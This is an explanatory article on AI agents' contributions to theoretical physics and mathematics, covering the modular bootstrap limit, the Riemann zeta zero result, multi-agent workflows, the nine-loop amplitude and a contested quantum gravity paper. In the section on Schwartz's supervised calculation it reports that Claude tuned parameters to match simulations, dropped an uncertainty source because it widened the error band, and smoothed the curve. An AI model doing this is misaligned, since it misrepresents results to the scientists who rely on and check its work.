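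OpenAI did this with Mellin transforms, which break a function into powers of the distance. A shorter route to the same number uses the integral

F(τ) = ∫ g(x) e^(iπτ|x|²) dx

where τ is a complex number with a positive imaginary part. If the mass of g is scaled to one, |F| is at most one. The Fourier transform relates F(τ) to F(−1/τ), and this gives a second limit: |F| is at most |τ|^(−d/2). The second limit is the stronger one when |τ| is greater than one.

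Both limits hold right up to the real axis, which is the boundary of the allowed values of τ. For a function like F, the logarithm of |F| at an interior point cannot exceed a weighted average of the limits along the boundary. At the point τ = iy, when y is small, this average gives

|F(iy)| ≤ e^(−yd/π), approximately

If all the mass of g were at distance r, |F(iy)| would be e^(−πyr²). The two expressions are compatible only if r is at least √d/π. If the mass is spread over many distances, the limits on F must be converted back into limits on g at each distance. These limits on g show that the mass closer to the origin than √d/π is exponentially small, so it cannot be half the total.

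The other half of the proof constructs functions whose r comes as close to √d/π as desired. Salmon adapted both halves to binary codes, which are sets of strings of zeros and ones chosen to differ in many places so that a receiver can correct errors. If half the digits carry information, the standard linear optimisation method allows the closest two strings to differ in at most a fraction 1/2 − 1/π of their places, or about 182 places in strings of 1,000 digits.

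Salmon's construction reaches its limit through a sequence of steps, none of which attains it alone. The value (1/2n) cot(π/4n) measures the strength of the bound from step n. It is 0.500 for n = 1, 0.604 for n = 2 and 0.622 for n = 3, and it approaches 2/π, or about 0.637, as n grows. The impossibility half shows that no construction of this kind can exceed 2/π. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggested the sequence.

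### From spheres to the bootstrap

The dimension of a primary state corresponds to r²/2 and the number of dimensions to 2c. With r = √d/π, the exact limit for theories with U(1)^c symmetry is therefore

Δ = d/2π² = c/π²

Afkhami-Jeddi and colleagues conjectured this value in 2020. In 2019, Hartman and colleagues had proved a slightly weaker bound, with leading term c/9.797. At c = 1,200, the exact result lowers the leading term from 122.5 to 121.6.

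The change matters more for sphere packing, where r is raised to the power d, which magnifies small differences. The density bound now falls as 2^(−0.6044d), compared with 2^(−0.5991d) for the 1978 bound. In 1,000 dimensions, the new expression is about 40 times smaller. The exponent is exact for the method of Cohn and Elkies, so improving it further would need a different method.

A theorem about Virasoro symmetry would not tighten the packing bound, because its equations match those of sphere packing only in part. After the descendants are divided out, each primary state contributes √t e^(−2πt(Δ − (c − 1)/12)). If r² is defined as 2(Δ − (c − 1)/12), this becomes

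√t e^(−πtr²)

which has the same form as a term in the sphere-packing sum. The factor √t corresponds to a packing in two dimensions, however large c is. The central charge enters only through the vacuum, for which r² is −(c − 1)/6, so the vacuum sits at an imaginary distance from the origin. With U(1)^c symmetry, by contrast, the vacuum sits at the origin and the central charge sets the number of dimensions.

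This difference removes the main ingredient of the packing proof. There, the limit |τ|^(−d/2) becomes very strong as d grows, which forces r to grow as √d. For Virasoro symmetry d is always two, so the limit is only 1/|τ|, and it gives nothing that grows with c. A proof of the exact slope has to use the vacuum instead. The vacuum sits at an imaginary distance, where waves become exponentials and g can be exponentially larger than at real distances.

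The known functions for 8 and 24 dimensions also carry over only partly. At general c, the function that Hartman and colleagues used is zero at Δ = (c + 4)/8 and at every whole step above it. For c = 1,200, these zeros are at 150.5, 151.5 and so on. To get a bound from this function, they had to show that the vacuum still contributes a positive amount. They used a smaller symmetry contained in Virasoro symmetry to split the vacuum's contribution into pieces with dimensions 2, 4, 6 and so on. The bound holds for every c from 12 upwards, but the computer results show that other functions give better bounds at large c. Reaching the exact slope therefore requires a different function, and a list of states to show that no function can improve on it.

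### A worked case

A theory with c = 1,200 has an AdS radius 800 times Newton's constant, so general relativity should describe it well. The lightest BTZ black hole has Δ = 100. The spinless bounds for Virasoro symmetry are:

| Source of the bound | Largest allowed gap at c = 1,200 |
|---|---|
| Hellerman | 200.5 |
| Hartman and colleagues, (c + 4)/8 | 150.5 |
| Afkhami-Jeddi and colleagues, fit to computer results | 134.4 |
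| Lowest value the spinless method could reach | 99.9 |

The fit should be accurate here, because it also predicted the value at c = 1,800. Its leading term, c/9.08, accounts for 132.2 of the 134.4, and most of the rest comes from a term proportional to the logarithm of c. An exact slope would give the leading term but not the smaller ones, so physicists would still need computers to find the bound at a particular c.

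The numerical work can also be used to check any proposed slope. At c = 1,200, the leading terms of the three formulas that Afkhami-Jeddi and colleagues fitted to their data differ by only about one. If an exact slope were far from all three, either the proof would contain a mistake or the pattern would change at much larger c.

On the gravity side, a state with Δ = 134.4 can be a BTZ black hole with a horizon radius of 0.59L and an entropy of about 737. The spinless method therefore cannot rule out a universe with no particles and no black holes smaller than this. The spectrum of such a universe looks wrong for a theory of gravity, because general relativity allows a BTZ black hole of any radius and there is no reason in it for the smaller ones to be missing.

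### What the simplest method cannot decide

Pure gravity would have its lightest primary state near Δ = 100 in this example, so it passes the spinless test whatever the exact slope is. The slope determines how much of the range above c/12 the method can exclude. If it is close to 1/9.08, about a third of the range between the lightest black hole and Hellerman's bound will remain allowed, however many derivatives a computer uses.

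Passing the test is also weak evidence that pure gravity exists. A list of states can satisfy Z(t) = Z(1/t) even with 3.7 states at one level, or with a spin of one half where only whole numbers are allowed. No real CFT has either flaw, so stronger versions of the bootstrap add back conditions that rule them out.

Adding spin is the best-developed of these. *Modular Bootstrap Revisited* imposed the full symmetry of the torus and compared the result with the spinless bound for c between 4 and 22. The slopes of both bounds seemed to fall steadily as c increased. The slope with spin might end up lower at large c, but the calculation could not establish whether it does. An exact spinless slope makes this comparison easier, because physicists need to calculate only the bound with spin. If the slope of that bound fell below the exact spinless value at large c, including spin would exclude theories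 that the simplest method cannot.

The twist argument of Benjamin and colleagues already suggests that spin matters. At c = 1,200, it would require a primary state with a twist of at most 74.9, whereas pure gravity has none below 99.9 apart from the vacuum. A theory could meet this requirement by including heavy states with low twist and large spin. Its gap in Δ could then be the same as pure gravity's, so a spinless bound on the gap would not distinguish it from pure gravity.

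Requiring whole numbers of states makes the problem harder because it is no longer linear. *Constraining the spectral gap of 2d CFTs just above c=1* (2026) studies theories near the opposite end of the range, where spacetime is far from smooth. Without the whole-number condition, the bound there is c/6 + 1/3, or 0.517 at c = 1.1. The paper reports both a search for functions that exclude a theory and a direct search for spectra. In the direct search, a computer starts with a finite list of states and adjusts it to reduce a score that measures how badly the list violates the modular equations. A low score identifies a candidate CFT but doesn't prove that it exists, because the list is finite and satisfies the equations only approximately.

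The theory with the largest gap may be a poor guide to gravity. At c = 12, for example, it is the Monster theory, whose energy levels are evenly spaced. Physicists expect black holes to be chaotic, with irregular energy levels that tend not to lie close together. *The Spectral Edge at Large Central Charge and Black Hole Statistics* therefore proposes asking instead how large the gap can be among CFTs whose levels have non-trivial statistics, a condition that the spinless equations do not impose.

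## How the agents worked and what people did

Claude worked on the Hawking-Page problem as a group of agents. An agent is an AI model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as code. Reed describes a small research group of copies of Claude Fable 5.2 and reports that Claude did almost every piece of the calculation independently.

That description doesn't specify how much people did. A person can choose the problem and let the model find a method, or suggest a method and leave only the calculation to the model. Someone also has to look for errors, write the paper and decide when the work is finished. Neither Reed nor EconoTimes gives the number of copies, their roles, their prompts, the running time or the cost, and neither describes how Claude worked on the modular bootstrap. Anthropic published most of these details for an earlier result on the Riemann zeta function,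 and that account is the best available guide to how such a group can work.

### How copies of one model share a task

Typically, one copy of the model coordinates other copies, called subagents. The coordinator breaks the task into parts and writes instructions for each subagent. A subagent usually starts with little more than those instructions, works on its part and sends back a written report. The coordinator reads the reports and decides what to do next.

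The copies all had the same training, so they differ only in their instructions and in what they have read since they started. Dividing the work still helps, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and a long calculation soon exceeds that limit. A new copy can also check an argument without having already accepted its early steps.

A coordinator could easily divide the calculation of b by giving each of the six shapes of diagram to a different subagent. Combining the results would be riskier. For example, if one subagent used the convention that makes λ half as large, its coefficients would be four times too big. Someone would probably notice the mistake in a diagram with an infinite part, because the infinities would no longer cancel in the total, but in a diagram without one it could go unnoticed and change the answer.

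### The zeta-function run of August 2026

Some of the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero determine how the prime numbers are distributed. According to the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved in August, all of these zeros lie on one line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 per cent of these zeros are on the line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased research version of Claude raised that figure to 67.2 per cent.

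Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. He left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none of them worked. Sumner told it to try again, and this time it spent a day and a half coordinating 60 or so subagents:

| Role | Subagents |
|---|---|
| Developed the key mathematical ideas | 2 |
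| Contributed ideas to those two | 13 |
| Tried to develop new ideas and failed | 30 |
| Checked the arguments | 13 |
| Helped write the first version of the paper | 2 |

Two thirds of the 45 subagents that looked for ideas found nothing useful. A human research group could hardly sustain that failure rate, but starting a copy of a model takes few resources and abandoning it takes none.

Claude worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting it write and run programs. The subagents ran 2,400 commands, or about 40 each, and wrote hundreds of short programs. They also made thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and refereed one another's work. Across both attempts Claude produced 31 million tokens (word fragments), or roughly 23 million words. Anthropic does not give the cost. At an assumed $50 per million tokens, the output would have cost about $1,550, and the text the agents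 read would have added to that.

During the run, Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Anthropic thinks these helped because Claude at first doubted that it could make meaningful progress. It may have learned in training that open problems are hard and that AI models are limited. Sumner supplied no mathematics, but the work would have ended after 650 failed ideas if he had not decided to continue.

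### Choosing the problem and the method

Physicists had stated the Hawking-Page problem in full in 2003, long before someone gave it to Claude or let Claude pick it. The modular bootstrap problem was also in the literature, along with a numerical estimate of the answer. A third physics problem that Claude solved in 2026, about particle collisions, came from outside Anthropic. It was a challenge to AI companies from the physicist and science writer Matt von Hippel (*Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, 2026).

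Claude had more influence over which question it answered in August than it did when calculating b. In August, Sumner asked it to settle the Riemann hypothesis, and it instead produced a result nobody had requested, about the proportion of zeros on the critical line. The task of calculating b was to find one number, so Claude could not switch to a different question.

For b, Claude's group also had a starting point in the method that Aharony and colleagues used for gluons in 2005, which it could have extended to scalars and matter particles. But the preprint reports two calculations by different methods, so at least one method must have differed from the 2005 one. Choosing a method took some judgement, because one that suits gluons can disturb supersymmetry.

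The modular bootstrap result probably required more invention than the calculation of b. If the limit is the one for Virasoro symmetry, the sphere-packing proof does not carry over directly, so Claude or a person had to find a new argument. The zeta-function run was also a search for an idea, and most of its subagents spent their time on ideas that failed, so it is a better guide to this result than to the calculation of b. Calculating b would need fewer agents looking for ideas and more working through diagrams and comparing answers.

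### What "almost" might leave out

Reed does not say which parts of the calculation Claude did not do independently. EconoTimes reports only one human contribution, the physicist's check of known cases, which tests the calculation but is not a step in it. The exceptions could therefore be minor, such as advice on conventions, or include a decision on which the whole result depends.

Counting steps would not distinguish between these possibilities. Suppose a physicist had told Claude how to cut off the infinite sums without spoiling supersymmetry. That advice might take one paragraph in a calculation with thousands of terms, so Claude would still have done almost all the steps. But a physicist who had been stuck on the problem might consider finding that method the hardest part.

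The decisive step in the zeta-function result was small but hard to find. It was seeing that the zeros on and off the line could go into one calculation. Anthropic describes the end of the argument as simply writing down an inequality, using tools that mathematicians had developed over several decades. Two subagents developed the key ideas, so the decisive step was Claude's, and outsiders can check this in the detailed transcripts Anthropic released. With a record of the prompts and the agents' messages for b, readers could tell whether its decisive steps were Claude's too.

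### Finding errors

Thirteen of the subagents in the August run worked only on checking. Claude had subagents review the proofs, search for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch. People then checked the result separately. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the paper and wrote a shorter version of the proof for experts. Two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, also examined it. Claude and another Anthropic employee, Eric Easley, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step.

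Thirteen subagents running the same model may all miss the same gap in a proof, because they were trained on the same data. Lean checks a proof by fixed rules, so it guards against this kind of shared error. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove.

The exact limit of the modular bootstrap is a theorem, so it could also have a Lean proof. The value of b is harder to verify this way. A computer could check the arithmetic, but a full proof would also need a formal version of the rules for quantum fields on a sphere, including the treatment of infinite sums. Agreement between different methods and with known cases is a more practical test of that calculation.

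Claude's subagents downloaded 54 papers in August to check that nobody had already found the result. In the first version of its post, Anthropic traced one of the main ingredients to four mathematicians but omitted earlier work by a mathematician named Aryan. Three days later, Anthropic replaced Claude's paper with a revision that had a clearer proof and more historical context. Anthropic now credits Aryan in the post as well, but does not explain there who noticed the omission.

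### Writing up and deciding to stop

In August, Claude offered, without being asked, to write up its findings. It wrote the first version with help from two subagents and also wrote the revision. It recommended that a human number theorist validate the work.

Hexagon, where the two physics preprints appeared, attaches labels to works on the same questions. One label records whether people wrote most of the text, and another records how much of the work a person understands. A preprint from 10 November, for example, has the labels "Primarily human-written text" and "Human understanding: all parts". Neither label implies the other, since a physicist could follow every step of a paper that Claude wrote, or write a paper about a calculation too long for anyone to follow.

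The Hexagon repository screens each deposit automatically, and a human moderator looks at it before it appears. There is no peer review, so acceptance does not mean that anyone has judged a result to be correct. Whoever deposits a paper decides when it is ready. Hexagon's subject list includes mathematical physics and quantum physics but not high-energy theory, where most specialists in gauge theory and holography work. Some of the people best able to check Claude's results may therefore not come across them there.

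Both physics problems have a recognisable end. The calculation of b is complete when it includes every diagram, the infinities cancel and a second method gives the same number. The bootstrap problem is solved when the upper and lower bounds meet. A group of agents can check for either without asking anyone. Claude had no such guidance when it worked on the Riemann hypothesis in August. After 650 failed ideas, nothing indicated whether the next was likely to work, which is partly why a person had to decide whether to continue.

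### Which model did the work

According to EconoTimes, the preprint names only an internal Claude research model, without a version, whereas Anthropic credits Fable 5.2. These are probably the same model, since Fable 5.2 was released two days after the date of the preprint. In August, Anthropic similarly called the model behind the zeta-function result an unreleased research version of Claude.

It is also possible that the research model was closely related to Fable 5.2, such as an earlier stage of its training. EconoTimes pointed out the missing version number on 11 November, and Anthropic still credited Fable 5.2 by name in its full account six days later. That makes a mistake less likely, but a version number in a revised preprint would be better evidence.

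The full account credits "Claude" in its heading and summary, but "Claude Fable 5.2" in the title that browsers and search engines use. Anthropic edited the page on 18 November, the day after publishing it, and copies of the post can carry either headline. Anthropic has not explained the difference. It is probably a choice of wording, since if Anthropic had meant to withdraw the credit to Fable 5.2, it would have had reason to change the title too.

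The launch post's joint credit to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 makes little difference, because they share one underlying model.

The exact model matters most to someone who wants to repeat the work. Anthropic's customers can use Fable 5.2, so if it did the calculation, a physicist could give it the same problem and see whether it finds b again. A fair test would also need the same arrangement of agents, similar prompts and a comparable amount of computing. It would also have to keep the agents from seeing the preprint, since they could look up the answer if they had internet access.

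## How the results compare with other AI work in theoretical physics

AI models contributed to several other results in theoretical physics in the year before Anthropic's announcement. The work left for a model depends on how much physicists have already worked out.

In a specified calculation, physicists have already defined the quantity they want and broadly know how to find it. To prove a conjecture, a model has to find an argument for a statement someone has already written down. To find a pattern or formula, it has to come up with the statement itself, usually from worked examples. Developing a new concept or theory means working on the definitions and assumptions from which calculations start.

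| Kind of contribution | AI work in physics, 2025–26 | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing a specified calculation | A collider prediction; a nine-loop amplitude; the coefficient b | A second method, and cases with known answers |
| Proving a conjecture | A proof about jamming; the exact modular bootstrap limit | Reading every step, or a proof checker |
| Finding a pattern or formula | A formula for gluon collisions | Examples the model had not seen, then a proof |
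| Proposing a concept or theory | A black hole entropy formula derived with GPT-6 | Consistency, known limits and, where possible, experiment |

The boundaries between the rows are loose. The modular bootstrap limit is in the second row because its value is of little use without a proof. But if this is the limit for Virasoro symmetry, Claude also had to find the exact value, because physicists had only a numerical estimate of c/9.08.

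### A supervised calculation

In December 2025 Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 could do a project suited to a second-year graduate student. The project was in quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force. When an electron and a positron collide at high energy, they produce a spray of particles. A number called the C-parameter describes the spray's shape, from close to 0 for two narrow jets flying apart to 1 for a spray that is even in every direction.

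Three particles can produce a C-parameter of at most 3/4. Larger values need at least one more particle, so the predicted distribution has a kink at 3/4, called the Sudakov shoulder. Near the kink, every term in the usual series contains large logarithms, so stopping after a few terms gives a meaningless result. Claude's task was to add up the largest parts of all the terms.

Schwartz chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself. He first asked for the whole paper in a single prompt, and every leading model failed. He then guided Claude with text prompts alone, without editing its files or pasting in his own calculations. Claude, GPT and Gemini drew up a plan with 102 tasks. By the end of the third day, Claude had completed 65 of them and written a 20-page draft.

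The draft looked professional, but Claude had adjusted parameters to make its plots agree with the simulations. In a later plot, it left out one source of uncertainty because including it made the error band look too wide, then smoothed the curve. The worst error was in the formula that everything else depended on, which splits the prediction into separate factors for the initial collision, the jets and the faint radiation around them. Claude had copied the formula from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz needed hours to confirm the mistake, but Claude corrected it after one short prompt.

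The project took two weeks, 110 drafts, 36 million tokens and more than 40 hours of computing on a local machine. Schwartz estimates that it would normally have taken a year. He credits Claude with all the calculations, although GPT solved the hardest integral, and he takes responsibility for the paper himself.

Schwartz had GPT and Gemini review Claude's work. Agreement among the three was usually a good sign, but in a few places all three had missed the same terms. Claude did both calculations of b, and two calculations by one model could share a mistake at least as easily as three models from different companies. Schwartz also found that Claude kept returning to textbook conventions after he had told it to use others. Opus 4.5 is much older than Fable 5.2, so its error rate is a poor guide to the newer model's, but the same kinds of error are still worth looking for.

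### Nine loops from one prompt

By late August 2026, a newer model had completed von Hippel's challenge, a frontier calculation in N=4 super-Yang-Mills, with almost no supervision. Claude's result on b concerns the same theory.

A scattering amplitude is a number whose squared size gives the probability of a particular outcome when particles collide. Physicists calculate it as a series in the coupling, and each further term adds a loop to the diagrams. Most calculations stop at two or three loops because the work grows exponentially. For six-particle collisions in the large-N version of this theory, Lance Dixon's group extended the calculation from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023, and Claude calculated the ninth.

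It used the method Dixon and others had developed, also called a bootstrap. A physicist writes the answer as a combination of candidate functions with unknown coefficients, instead of adding up diagrams. At nine loops, each function involves up to 18 nested integrals. The physicist then imposes conditions that any correct amplitude must satisfy. For example, when two of the six particles travel in the same direction, the answer must reduce to the one for five particles. Each condition rules out some combinations, and enough conditions leave only one.

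Anthropic's researchers used Fable 5.1, a public model, in Claude Science, the company's system for scientists. They described the problem in one sentence, then asked only for progress reports every few hours. The model ran for several days and calculated the amplitude by two independent routes, according to 张 (2026), *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*, in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. The routes agreed on all of the more than 100,000 non-zero coefficients, and each cost between $1,000 and $2,000. Dixon, who works at Stanford and the SLAC laboratory, verified the result independently, and the files are public.

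In his blog post *It Got to My Field* (4gravitons 2026), von Hippel gives two reasons not to overrate the achievement. First, the calculation had a clear recipe, which physicists had refined over several papers. He had expected it to need either a great deal of computing power or a new technique, but it needed neither. Second, another group obtained most of the answer at about the same time, with much less help from AI. At least 90 per cent of the computing cost went on running the language model, so a person who wrote the code without AI could have done the calculation for perhaps $200 or less.

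Dixon's check establishes that the answer is right, but readers have only Anthropic's account of how little people intervened. Von Hippel has not seen the model's logs, and Anthropic paid him for his guest post about the result. He finds the company's account plausible, partly because anyone can try similar problems on the same public model.

Schwartz's attempt with a single prompt failed, and another single-prompt attempt succeeded only about eight months later, which suggests rapid progress. But Schwartz's problem was harder to specify. It required judgement about which approximations to make, and a wrong formula could look natural even to him. In the amplitude calculation, a wrong guess soon violates one of the conditions.

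The calculation of b falls between these two. It has a definite answer and a precedent for gluons, but there was no series of earlier results in the same theory to build on. Someone calculating nine loops can first reproduce loops one to eight. The smaller number of loops does not make b the easier problem, because Aharony and colleagues had no comparable bootstrap for a hot gas on a sphere. Dixon's group had been adding a loop every two or three years, while b remained uncalculated for 23 years. That might mean that b was harder, or only that fewer people were working on it.

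### Problems that suit the model

Schwartz later changed how he chose problems. In October 2026 he described letting Claude look for questions that fit its abilities, which he called "Claude-shaped" problems (Schwartz 2026, *Claude-shaped science*). This approach led him to build BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. Similar calculations appear in many sciences, and Claude found links to ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields.

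Many of these links were correct but, at first, of little scientific interest. Schwartz brought in specialists to steer the work towards questions that mattered in each field. A second method or a proof checker could not have shown which questions those were. For b, physicists had established in 2003 that the answer mattered, when they explained what each sign would mean.

### A formula for gluons and a proof about jamming

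In February 2026 OpenAI and four academic physicists published a result about collisions between gluons. Every gluon has a helicity, plus or minus, depending on which way it spins about its direction of motion. Textbooks give an argument that the simplest amplitude, with no loops, is zero if exactly one gluon is minus and the rest are plus. They found that this argument fails, and the amplitude can be nonzero, when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way. This is possible only if momenta can be complex numbers or spacetime has two dimensions of time.

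The physicists calculated the amplitude by hand for up to six gluons, and the expressions grew rapidly longer as the number of gluons increased. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. Another OpenAI model, working for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The physicists then checked it against a standard method for building amplitudes for many gluons from those for fewer, and against a rule for what happens when one gluon has almost no energy.

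People chose the question, found the exception and worked out the examples, and the model supplied the general formula. In its monthly roundup of AI in science, Anthropic (2026) judged that the non-zero amplitude was the main result and would have been interesting without the formula. The formula did make further work possible, and the physicists reported that they had already used the same approach for gravitons.

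The physicist Alexandru Lupsasca had until recently used ChatGPT mainly to proofread grant proposals. He changed his mind about it after getting stuck on an equation for the magnetic fields around pulsars (Harvard Gazette, 2026). A paid version of ChatGPT solved the equation in 11 minutes using an identity from an obscure Norwegian journal of the 1950s, but made a typo in the answer. Finding the identity took wide reading more than a new idea, and the solution was easy to check by substituting it back into the equation.

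The jamming proof associated with the theorists Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi took about 40 prompts. Jamming occurs when loose grains lock into a rigid mass, as ground coffee does in a vacuum pack. Forty prompts leave far more room for human guidance than the single sentence that started the nine-loop calculation, but the model could still have had most of the ideas. The count alone doesn't show who found the decisive step. Who found it matters less for judging whether the proof is right, because a mathematician can follow the argument without knowing where it came from.

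### The entropy formula derived with GPT-6

Unlike the work above, *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposes a new theory of gravity. It appeared on 25 November 2026, eight days after Anthropic's full account, and credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to develop several calculations and proofs over many months. Its only author, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, is a physicist at Stanford who also works on OpenAI's reasoning team, according to *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (Faisal, 2026). The work used about 400 million tokens, 11 times as many as Schwartz's project. *GPT-6 против Claude* (Antipov, 2026) points out that the paper does not specify which parts the model solved or how independently it worked.

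The theory describes four-dimensional spacetime without matter. It starts with a causal diamond, the region enclosed by one shell of light spreading out from an event and another converging on a later event. The two shells cross on a closed surface called the corner, whose area takes the place of the black hole's area.

Einstein's equations include constraints, which restrict the possible states of the gravitational field at any one moment. These constraints can be solved exactly along the light rays that bound the diamond. Chandrasekaran solves them first, then applies quantum theory only to the quantities they leave free. He defines a clock that measures how far a light ray travels, in a suitable unit, from near the first event to the corner. Gravitational waves delay the ray, so an upper limit on the clock's reading restricts both the waves in the diamond and the area of its corner. He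 argues from this limit that the diamond has only a finite number of independent states.

The entropy follows in a few lines. Let s be the area of the corner divided by 4G, with ħ equal to one. The action for gravity gives each state i a weight of e^(−sᵢ). If Z is the sum of all the weights, the probability of a state is e^(−sᵢ)/Z, and the standard formula for entropy gives

S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ = ⟨s⟩ + ln Z

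The average ⟨s⟩ is the Bekenstein–Hawking entropy, A/4G. For a large black hole that does not rotate, Chandrasekaran finds that Z grows only as a power of the area, so

S = A/4G + (257/90) ln(A/4G)

For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, the second term adds about 500 to an entropy of 10⁷⁷, which is too little for any measurement to detect. Chandrasekaran's calculation lets the mass vary. After adjusting for this, he recovers the logarithmic term that the physicist Ashoke Sen had found by another method.

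Jonathan Oppenheim, who develops a rival theory, responded the next day in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (Oppenheim 2026). He accepts that the classical part, solving the constraints along light rays, "looks sound". Most of his objections concern what the paper assumes when it moves from classical to quantum gravity. The order in which quantum operators are multiplied can change the result, so one classical theory can lead to several quantum theories. Solving the constraints before introducing quantum mechanics may also give a different theory from solving them afterwards. He also thinks the paper assumes, without showing, that its predictions have the central symmetry of general relativity, independence from the choice of coordinates.

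Oppenheim also objects that the paper does not count microscopic states, although its abstract reports the entropy. In the derivation above, the area is already in the weight e^(−s), so the formula gives A/4G for any list of states, provided that Z is finite and grows slowly. The result therefore depends on the proof that the number of states is finite, and he argues that this proof assumes a finite sum at the start.

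Oppenheim also asked a group of Claude agents to list the known obstacles to this approach and check how the paper dealt with each. They listed 21 and judged that the paper solves one minor obstacle, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and does not mention the other seven. Oppenheim has not checked every detail of the agents' work, so the tally is weaker evidence than his own arguments.

Chandrasekaran also lists some of these gaps as open questions. He asks whether different operator orderings lead to the same predictions, and whether imposing the constraints after quantising would give the same results. He says a fully rigorous proof about the clock still lacks a step.

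Mogni (2026) went further in a formal reply three days after Oppenheim's post. *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"* argues that the paper has not established that any states satisfy the limit on the clock, or that their number is finite if they do. The delay of a light ray depends on the square of a quantity called shear, which measures how gravitational waves distort a bundle of rays. Quantum fields fluctuate even in empty space, so this square is never zero. On a short stretch of the ray, the uncertainty principle sets a minimum fluctuation inversely proportional to the stretch's length. Halving every stretch doubles both the minimum on each one and the number of stretches, so the total quadruples.

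In a continuous spacetime the halving never stops, and the smallest possible delay eventually exceeds any limit, so no state would be left to count. A theorist could subtract the fluctuations of empty space, as is usual in quantum field theory, but the remaining delay could then be negative, which removes the argument for a maximum area. Mogni also proves that for one simplified clock with this subtraction, infinitely many states lie below any limit above the minimum reading.

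Mogni's argument about delays applies to weak waves on a fixed round background. The full theory might avoid the problem if its other variables cancelled the fluctuations, but whether they do is an open question. Mogni has therefore found a gap in the derivation without showing that the formula is false. Recovering Sen's term does not close the gap, because an incomplete derivation can still give a known answer.

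The dispute began over premises, and Mogni extended it to the proofs. Claude's two November results are less open to objections about premises. The calculation of b assumes N=4 super-Yang-Mills, and the modular bootstrap assumes the rules of two-dimensional CFTs. A physicist might doubt that we can learn much from either about gravity in our universe, but that would not change the sign of b or the exact limit.

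### Why physics is harder to check than mathematics

Oppenheim contrasts the dispute with recent AI results in mathematics, many of which come with proofs in Lean, and writes that physics has nothing comparable. That is true of most physics, but some problems in theoretical physics are purely mathematical. For example, Lean could check a proof of the gluon formula once someone had defined the amplitude.

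Lean can check a statement only if every term in it has an exact definition and every step in its proof follows from accepted rules. Physicists often work without either. They discard terms they expect to be small, exchange the order of infinite sums, and remove infinities by procedures they trust because the results have agreed with experiment. Schwartz says that research problems in physics depend less on formal proof than on choosing the right approximation. In his own project, Claude's wrong formula was correct for a different system, so checking the algebra that followed from it would not have exposed the mistake.

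Formalising an argument would at least force its author to state every assumption, but it would not show that the assumptions hold. For example, someone could write Chandrasekaran's entropy formula in Lean as a theorem about any theory with a finite Z that grows at the required rate. Lean could verify the proof even if his theory of gravity did not meet those conditions. The problem is milder for the modular bootstrap. A computer could confirm that no CFT has a gap above the limit, but the conclusion about gravity also relies on the unproved holographic duality.

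When a result has no formal proof, physicists check it against known cases, second methods and, when they can, experiments. They can compare the C-parameter prediction with collider data, and a specialist who knows the eight lower orders well can check the nine-loop amplitude against them. No experiment is available to test a new theory of quantum gravity, and there are few exact answers for it to reproduce. Every serious candidate already aims to match the best known of these, the black hole entropy formula A/4G.

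## Do the results herald a revolution in scientific discovery?

On their own, the two results probably don't herald a revolution in scientific discovery. They are strong evidence that AI agents can answer hard questions that physicists have already posed. A revolution would also need agents that find good questions and new theories, and the results offer little evidence that Claude can do that.

### Reactions to the two results

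Elia calls the announcement a significant step for AI in basic research, because specialists had been unable to complete the calculations and proofs for years. 虎嗅网's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), an essay on a Chinese news site, praises both results and points out that each has a clear question and an answer that others can check. A second team can recalculate b, and the proof of the exact limit has already passed a check in Lean. According to the essay, Claude found this limit with a method from sphere packing.

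Physicists also said a lot that autumn about AI in general and about other AI results. Their remarks help in judging whether a revolution is coming, but they were not about b or the modular bootstrap.

The case for a revolution depends on five claims:

- The two problems mattered to specialists.
- The problems were hard, and specialists had not simply neglected them.
- Claude did the decisive work.
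- Models that can solve well-posed problems will also find new problems and theories.
- Physics advances slowly because work of this kind is slow.

The claims about the results themselves hold up fairly well. The claims about what will follow from them are much weaker.

### Did the problems matter?

Before Claude solved the two problems, specialists had said that both mattered. In 2003, Aharony and colleagues explained what each sign of b would mean and began the calculation. In October 2026, a paper on black hole statistics still described the largest possible gap as the flagship question of the modular bootstrap.

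A sceptic could reply that the answers changed little. The negative sign of b fits the simpler of the two phase diagrams from 2003, and the exact limit replaces a numerical estimate that was probably close. Physicists made a similar complaint about the AI proof, announced by OpenAI in October, that pure Yang-Mills theory exists as a consistent mathematical theory. One dismissed it as tidying up for extremely mathematical people, 虎嗅网 reports. Accelerator experiments had confirmed the theory decades earlier, so most physicists had never doubted it.

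The complaint fits b less well. Physicists could not safely guess its sign, so the result was news, if only to a small group. Researchers who want a better bound at large c also now know exactly how far the spinless method can go, so they can focus on spin instead.

### Were they hard, or only neglected?

The fact that b went uncalculated for 23 years doesn't show how much effort physicists put into calculating it. Aharony and colleagues finished the gluon version within two years, but nobody published the N=4 version. It may have been too hard, or physicists may have decided that one number wasn't worth years of error-prone work. Both explanations are probably partly true. The 2003 group had planned to do the N=4 calculation from the start and had a method, so lack of interest cannot be the only reason.

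The modular bootstrap had physicists' attention. They improved its bounds repeatedly between 2009 and 2020 and were still working on it in the summer of 2026. That June, MIT physicist Jesse Thaler gave a lecture in Paris titled *Descending into the Modular Bootstrap* (Thaler, 2026).

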